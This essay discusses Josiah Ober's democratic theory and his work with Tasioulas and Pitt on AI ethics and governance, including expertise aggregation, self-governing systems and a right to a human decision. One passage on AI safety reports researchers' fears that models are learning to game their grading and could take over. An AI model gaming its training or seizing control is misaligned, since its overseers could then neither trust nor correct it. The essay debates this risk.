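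The game fits the story closely, since Herodotus says explicitly that Deioces wanted power and reports what the Medes feared. It doesn't follow that Herodotus had a general theory of such situations, and a modern reader with many games to choose from can find one to match almost any story about clever people. The story also supports Hobbes, because the Medes accept a master in return for order. Nobody in the story proposes that they take turns as judges, as the Athenians later did.

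Ober returned to that alternative with Brook Manville in *The Civic Bargain* (2023), a book about how democracy survived or failed in Athens, Rome, Britain and the United States. They asked how a society could "govern itself without an external boss," according to an interview by Jonathan Movroydis. They answer that citizens have to keep making bargains that leave nobody fully satisfied, and need enough goodwill toward one another to continue.

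### A method for using experts

A crowd of citizens has to work out whom to believe, whereas a boss can call in an expert. Ober warns in *Demopolis* that collecting everything everyone knows may do more harm than having too little information. He had proposed a method for sorting that knowledge, called relevant expertise aggregation, in *Democracy's Wisdom*, a 2013 article in the *American Political Science Review*.

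The best-known argument that groups choose well comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. If each of 101 voters has a 60 percent chance of picking the better of two options, and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. If each has only a 40 percent chance, the majority will be wrong just as often. Condorcet's voters also choose between two fixed options without learning from each other. Long discussion would help them share what they know and find other options, but a city under attack may not have time for it.

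Ober looked for something in between, and found a hint in the *Politics*, where Aristotle remarks that a crowd can be a good judge of music and poetry because different people judge different parts of a work, and all of them together judge the whole. In Ober's method, the voters first identify the fields of knowledge that bear on a decision and how much each should count. Experts in each field then make their case. The voters don't need to be experts, but they must judge the experts' arguments and reputations well enough to tell which option does best in each field. The group then combines the results across fields.

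In a simplified, invented example, a coastal town that often floods can build a sea wall, restore a marsh that absorbs the water, or do nothing. After listening to the experts, the voters score each option from 0 to 10 in three fields.

| Field and weight | Sea wall | Marsh | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering (40%) | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| Public finance (30%) | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Fishing (30%) | 3 | 8 | 9 |
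| Weighted total | 5.1 | 7.0 | 5.8 |

The marsh wins because it does fairly well on everything, though it doesn't come first in any field. The engineers would build the wall, and a simple vote with one ballot per field would go two to one for doing nothing.

The result depends heavily on the weights. If finance counts for 50 percent and engineering for only 20, doing nothing beats the marsh by 7.4 to 6.8. Experts have an interest in arguing for more weight on their own field, and whoever sets the weights may in effect make the decision. So the choice is still political, and citizens who want to keep control of it can't leave the weights to specialists.

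### From citizens to programs

A procedure with such definite steps is fairly easy to turn into software. Jeremy Pitt, an engineer at Imperial College London, works on self-organizing systems, in which people or programs make and change their own rules without an outside controller. For example, when a group of houses shares solar panels and a battery, a program in each house requests power, and the programs need rules for dividing it and for dealing with any program that cheats. Pitt and his colleagues had already coded the principles that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom found in communities that managed shared fisheries, forests and pastures for generations.

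In 2017 Pitt, Ober and the computer scientist Ada Diaconescu published a paper on managing knowledge in self-governing systems. The subject was close to the aggregation, alignment and codification of knowledge that Ober had described in Athens. Neither Ober nor Pitt seems to have explained in print how they came to work together.

In 2018 the two of them, with Rui Cardoso and Emma Hart, adapted relevant expertise aggregation for choosing policies in systems that adjust collectively to changing conditions. Programs have an advantage over citizens here because their past advice can leave a complete record, so others can check how often it was right instead of relying on reputation. But a system that admits unknown programs is easy to deceive, since one owner can enter a thousand programs that all rate each other as reliable.

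Another paper that year, Pitt and Ober's *Democracy by Design* (2018), covered the founding rules of Demopolis and appeared in the proceedings of a conference in Trento, Italy. Pitt describes a series of simulation experiments on participation, legislation and entrenchment, the three rules that Ober's founders adopt. The experiments were set in an open system, which members can join and leave and whose designer can't assume that they will all cooperate.

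Without these rules, the few members who still take part can become an oligarchy when most others stop, one member can become an autocrat by controlling how the rules change, and a majority with no entrenched limits can vote a minority out of its rights. According to Pitt, the experiments demonstrated that a system founded on basic democracy can "mitigate the risks" of oligarchy, autocracy and majority tyranny, which is a weaker claim than saying it can prevent them. He infers that designers can first use basic democracy as a stable platform and then add values such as distributive justice, the same order Ober had proposed for human states.

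A simulation is a good way to find gaps in a set of rules. Ober can write in a book that citizens will penalize free riders without giving details, but a programmer has to specify who counts as a free rider, who notices, what the penalty is and what happens if nobody imposes it. Researchers can also run the program thousands of times with more free riders or more ambitious members, which a historian can't do with Athens.

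Simulations are much weaker evidence about people, because the researchers decide how the programs behave. If the programs are written to take part whenever they would gain more than they lose, a successful run shows what follows from that assumption, but not whether citizens behave that way. Real would-be tyrants also bribe, frighten and lie in ways a programmer may not have thought of.

Civic dignity is probably the hardest part of the theory to transfer. Pitt does not list it among the subjects of the experiments, and it is unclear what humiliating a program would mean. But Ober thinks that among people, freedom and equality are only formalities without civic dignity.

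## What does Ober argue about AI ethics and governance?

Since 2021 Ober has written about AI as a new kind of servant. A program can take orders, though it probably can't be humiliated. Ober worries about how such a servant might affect the people who rely on it and, if it ever came to resemble a person, about how they would be treating it.

### Servitude under a kind master

Ober first set out the argument in October 2021, at a workshop called "Against Modern Indentured Servitude," and published the talk in 2022 as *Human Flourishing, Servitude, and Why They Are Incompatible*. He asked what is wrong with servitude even when the master never harms his servants. Philip Pettit and Quentin Skinner, two theorists of political freedom, answer that a kind master could turn cruel at any time, so the servant must always be on guard. Ober agreed but thought this answer was incomplete.

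Ober found the rest in Aristotle's idea of flourishing, a life that goes well through the exercise of human capacities. Someone wired to a pleasure machine may feel happy all day without flourishing. The capacities that matter most are the ones Ober had stressed in *Demopolis*: social life, language and reason, including reasoning about right and wrong. Aristotle observed that ants produce common goods without a ruler, and Ober thinks people can do so too, by ruling and being ruled in turn. A servant never takes a turn at ruling, however kind the master, and the servant's capacities wither.

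Ober applied the argument to workplaces and social media, where an owner usually sets the rules for everyone else, but he didn't support this step well enough. A user can easily leave a social network, which no slave could do. Pettit and Skinner can account for that difference because they ask how much power one person has over another. Ober's version seems to make almost any organization objectionable if its members don't make its rules. When an audience member pointed out that universities are deeply hierarchical, he replied that some people will always know more than others and that citizens must keep experts accountable, which doesn't address the power of bosses.

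He then turned to machines. Aristotle believed that a good community needs a lot of menial labor and that doing it under orders corrupts people. He also remarked that masters would need no slaves if shuttles could weave and lyres play by themselves. Ober thinks we have such machines or soon will. If these machines are "permanently ruled over" and have a kind of intelligence that being ruled doesn't damage, they could spare people the drudgery. Ober admitted that he had no idea how to build such a machine.

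### Aristotle's imaginary slaves

Aristotle's own solution was natural slavery, the doctrine that some people are fit only to be directed as living tools. Ober lectured on this doctrine at Oxford on 16 June 2022, as announced in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Inaugural Annual Lecture with Josiah Ober*, and made it the subject of a panel discussion the next day. He proposed ancient history as a third resource for AI ethics, alongside analytic philosophy and science fiction.

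In his abstract, Ober calls ancient slavery a prototype of one version of AI. Greek slaves worked as laborers, prostitutes, bankers and government clerks, and were hard to tell from free people. Their owners therefore faced questions that owners of intelligent machines may also face, such as what counts as mistreating an instrument, whether it can be a friend, and what happens after it is freed.

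Aristotle's natural slave can carry out a long series of steps toward a goal but can't judge whether the goal is worth pursuing. This describes fairly well what many companies want from an AI system, but Ober rejects it as a description of any human being. People who profit from a servant have a strong motive to decide that it has no interests of its own. Ober thinks Aristotle believed in natural slaves because his ideal city needed their labor, even though he conceded that they have no distinguishing marks.

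Ober can accept the objection that Aristotle was wrong about Greek slaves because they were people, while someone who says the same of a program may be right. He told his 2021 audience only that *if* machine intelligence became truly human, forcing it to serve would raise the same moral problem. But his plan requires somebody to determine whether a machine has reached that point, and Aristotle's theory failed on a similar question. A company that sells AI labor would have even more reason than Aristotle to decide in its own favor.

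Tasioulas, the institute's first director, chaired the panel. The commentators were the philosopher Richard Sorabji, the classicist Armand D'Angour and the political theorists Hélène Landemore and Teresa Bejan. Oxford released a recording.

Slavery can also be a warning about how relying on slaves affects the master's mind. Jacqueline Arthur-Montagne (2026), in *Slaves and Other “Artificial Intelligences”*, retells Seneca's story of Calvisius Sabinus, a rich Roman who bought slaves trained to memorize the Greek poets. At dinner they fed him lines to repeat. He insisted that he knew whatever anyone in his household knew, although he had learned nothing from them.

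### What is AI for?

In *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, Ober and Tasioulas (2024) argue that AI does not call for a new ethics, because Aristotle's is enough once we remove his views on slaves and women. They wrote the white paper for a one-day conference in Athens on 20 June 2024, next to the site of Aristotle's school, the Lyceum. Tasioulas's institute organized the conference with Stanford and Demokritos, a Greek research center, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Lyceum Project*.

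They begin with the same human capacities. Nobody can exercise these fully alone, so a political community exists to let every member do so. As in *Demopolis*, exercising them fully includes sharing in ruling. They conclude that flourishing requires a far more participatory democracy than any large state has now. They write that most people in today's democracies are not truly citizens, because their role is too passive.

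The last step of the argument, that a life without politics is incomplete, is the weakest. A nurse lives among others, reasons about right and wrong, and talks with people all day. Ober and Tasioulas accept that good lives take many forms, so it is not clear why hers would need politics to be complete. Their argument supports giving her a share in ruling better than it supports the claim that she needs to use it.

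Ober and Tasioulas also reject the assumption, which they attribute to the AI scientist Stuart Russell, that morality means satisfying as many human preferences as possible. Preferences can come from ignorance or prejudice, and if enough Romans enjoyed watching lions kill a few Christians, adding up preferences could make the killing a duty. Ober and Tasioulas think there are many goods, with no common scale for measuring them. Hard choices therefore often have several acceptable answers, and a machine can't calculate the best one.

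They think AI should be an intelligent tool that extends human capacities without replacing their exercise. They would gladly give machines dangerous or demeaning work. But a job can also be a source of achievement, friendship and self-respect, and a basic income replaces only the wage. They doubt that games could make up for the rest, since getting a ball into a hole matters much less than healing a patient. They want employees to have a say in how their workplaces use AI, somewhat as German employees do on company boards.

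This is persuasive for work that people find worthwhile, but it leaves many cases open. If software translates well enough for most purposes, a translator loses work she loves and thousands of people can read things they couldn't read before. Ober and Tasioulas offer no rule for weighing this loss against this gain, and would leave the decision to democratic debate.

They think AI could also help with that debate. Software could draw a random sample of citizens to set the agenda, an idea they take partly from Landemore. It could give all citizens the same information in the form each finds easiest, circulate proposals, and measure how many people support each one and how strongly. They recognize that an elite could capture such a system. Tailoring the presentation would make capture harder to detect, because each citizen would see only her own version and couldn't easily check that her neighbor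 got the same facts.

### More liberalism, or less?

Brendan McCord, chair of the Cosmos Institute, which helped to fund the conference, disagreed with his hosts in his speech there. In *Tool or Tyrant*, he accepted that AI should be a tool for flourishing but objected that Ober and Tasioulas had misjudged the market, which he credited with bringing modern medicine, plentiful art and more leisure. His main fear was "soft despotism," in which people become passive because a central authority or an algorithm manages everything for them. He wanted liberalism to draw a richer idea of human life from Aristotle while protecting individuals from anyone who tried to impose one.

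Some of this criticism is unfair. Ober and Tasioulas call the market "invaluable" and object only to making wealth the goal. They also hold that a coerced choice can't be virtuous. But they want governments to regulate AI that degrades the free use of human capacities, so an official would have to decide which machines do that. McCord said that even an automatic toilet flusher takes away a tiny act of virtue, which shows how far such regulation could go.

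Tasioulas later took the opposite approach in *The classical key to the AI revolution*, published in Engelsberg Ideas. He took from *Demopolis* the view that a state can be democratic without being liberal, and proposed democracy alone as a basis for global rules on AI. The United States and the European Union could then cooperate without settling their differences over free speech, and India could join them despite its attitude to privacy. He also expects growing pressure for democracy in China, but that change is uncertain and may take a long time. He and Ober had already written that AI regulation can't work globally without China, so the rules would need China's agreement well before then.

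Tasioulas is more convincing about companies. Meta, which owns Facebook, has an Oversight Board of about two dozen experts who review how the company handles free speech. Tasioulas asks why so few people should define the rights of users worldwide, and suggests that a broader group of those affected should define them.

### Is safety too narrow a goal?

In November 2023 the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Ober and Tasioulas think safety is a poor choice of main goal for regulation, since it doesn't include any positive aim for AI. They also think a focus on safety tends to draw attention away from privacy, discrimination and working conditions, and makes regulation look like a technical job for experts, when much of the work is choosing between values.

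They call anxiety about human extinction "rather far-fetched," though they later add that nobody can dismiss it altogether. They take misuse by terrorists and authoritarian governments seriously, but doubt that AI would destroy humanity on its own initiative. They say this fear often depends on utilitarian ethics and on giving people thousands of years from now the same weight as people alive today. They also doubt that a machine with the full range of human intelligence would be obtuse enough to kill everyone to make paper clips.

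Two prominent AI researchers made the contrary case at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years," Forbes Australia (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'*. The worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, said that superintelligence is closer than expected and that we don't know how to control it. He had warned in June that the new beings we are creating will soon be much smarter than us, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*.

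This argument doesn't depend on utilitarianism or the distant future, because a takeover within three years would happen to people now alive. It also doesn't assume that the machine is obtuse, since a system could understand morality and still pursue whatever its training had rewarded. Ober and Tasioulas cite Aristotle's distinction between practical wisdom and "cleverness," the ability to reach any goal, good or bad, and they complain that the AI world takes cleverness for the whole of intelligence. A machine with enormous cleverness and no wisdom is roughly what Christiano fears. His three years are only a forecast, and developers may find better ways to train models, but a takeover would be bad enough that preventing it deserves a high priority even at fairly low odds. Ober and Tasioulas are right that regulators need other goals besides safety, but they dismiss this danger too easily.

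Ober and Tasioulas also expect AI to lack a human nature for the foreseeable future. In *Why AI Needs Aristotle*, a preview from May 2024, they said this of any system that "might be developed" in that time. In the white paper three weeks later, they said it only of systems "likely to be developed," a slightly more cautious claim.

Part of their claim was that language models lack common sense and make spectacular errors that no normal person would make. AI systems have since proved famous mathematical conjectures, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They still make odd mistakes, but an argument based on their general incompetence no longer works.

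Another part of the argument is that AI systems lack the kind of life humans have. They have no childhood, no body that ages and no death to fear, and better test results don't change this. It is difficult to say whether AI can do the right thing *because* it is right. Ober and Tasioulas predict that machines will imitate virtue more and more convincingly without having it. If so, a machine's good behavior can't prove the prediction wrong, and it is hard to see what evidence could.

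### A right to a human decision

The white paper ends by proposing a new human right covering decisions that seriously affect a person's rights, duties or basic interests. Under the proposal, AI would not make some of these decisions at all. For the rest, people could either opt out of an AI decision beforehand or appeal to a human afterwards. Ober and Tasioulas leave it to democratic debate to settle which protection applies to which decisions, and they expect societies to reach different answers. European data protection law already contains a limited right of this kind.

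Their main example is an AI judge, which could be quick and consistent. That matters a great deal in a country like India, where some 30 million cases are waiting. They argue that a litigant would still lose something even if the verdicts were correct. The litigant would not get the real reason for the verdict. A system called Lex Machina, for example, predicts American patent cases about as well as top lawyers do, but it relies partly on the judge's name and the money at stake, neither of which is a reason for either side to win. The litigant would also lose a person who can answer for the decision. They also argue that mercy means more from someone who might have ended up in the same position.

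They also list hiring but don't develop the example. A company might get 2,000 applications and use software to reject 1,900, including one from a bookkeeper who spent three years caring for her father. The software has learned that people with gaps in their employment tend to leave sooner, so it gives her a low score. It may also produce a polite explanation about her experience that doesn't reflect why she was rejected. The manager can answer for buying the software, but he never considered her case. If he had, he might have understood the gap, although an employer doesn't owe an applicant mercy the way a judge might owe it to a defendant.

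Elsewhere, Ober and Tasioulas mention hiring as a choice with several acceptable answers, because employers can reasonably weigh expertise, enthusiasm, loyalty and honesty differently. A single score hides this weighting, which possibly nobody at the company chose.

Appeals would be practical. If a tenth of the rejected applicants appealed and each file took ten minutes, the company would need about 32 hours, compared with 333 hours to read every application. The reviewer would need the power to overrule the software, and he would have to read each file before seeing its score, since otherwise he might simply confirm it. He might also be more prejudiced than the software. For hiring, this makes a right of appeal more attractive than a ban, because an applicant who trusts the software more than the manager can choose not to appeal.

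### When software helps to govern

Pitt, Mertzani and Ober (2025) observe that language models have also increased the number of job applications by making it easy to apply, so employers use language models to filter the applicants. This leaves applicants and employers further apart. Their paper, *Self-governing systems*, is mainly about groups in which people and AI systems make and apply rules together, with no outside authority to correct them.

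One of their examples is a shared office where software manages the heating and lighting, learns what people like, and suggests changes. If its designers have told it to save energy, it may keep turning off the heating while people who want to work in comfort keep turning it back on. The authors call such software an agent because it chooses among options without waiting for instructions. They say it is not a person and so has no rights of its own, but they leave open whether that could change.

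They are more concerned about what happens to the people. Software that sets the options can control a group even if people make every choice. People may also defer to a system that seems cleverer than they are, or fail to notice that it serves someone outside the group. The authors therefore want members to give informed consent that they can withdraw, and to be able to challenge decisions and change the rules. They endorse a right to a human decision and a right to an explanation, and add that a group can't cancel rights just because circumstances have changed. They put human values first as long as AI systems aren't persons. The same rule can also affect people and AI systems very differently. For example, automatic termination for breaking the rules is much less serious for a program than for a person.

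In theory, a tool can also be an agent, because "agent" describes what the software does and "tool" describes whose purposes it should serve. Aristotle's imaginary looms were both, since he pictured them as tools that could see what to do in advance. The two are harder to combine in practice. In the white paper, Ober and Tasioulas say that people use a tool only after they have settled the moral ends and means. But Pitt, Mertzani and Ober want AI to help people explore and refine new rules, which can affect the ends people choose.

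The office could keep its software a tool by reserving some decisions for people. The members might vote that the temperature must never fall below 19 degrees and let the software save as much energy as it can within that limit. The software could show them how much energy a limit of 18 would save, but only they could change the limit. They could also replace the software if they disliked the results. If the software could lower the limit itself, or if the members no longer knew how to run the building without it, it would be their boss.

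Pitt, Mertzani and Ober lean toward this solution. They call the distinction between person and tool "still the essential one," and warn that involving AI in making basic rules might be unsafe. But they don't specify which decisions people must keep making themselves. They note that the law already treats companies as persons and might one day do the same for programs. If those programs could vote, one owner might control many votes.
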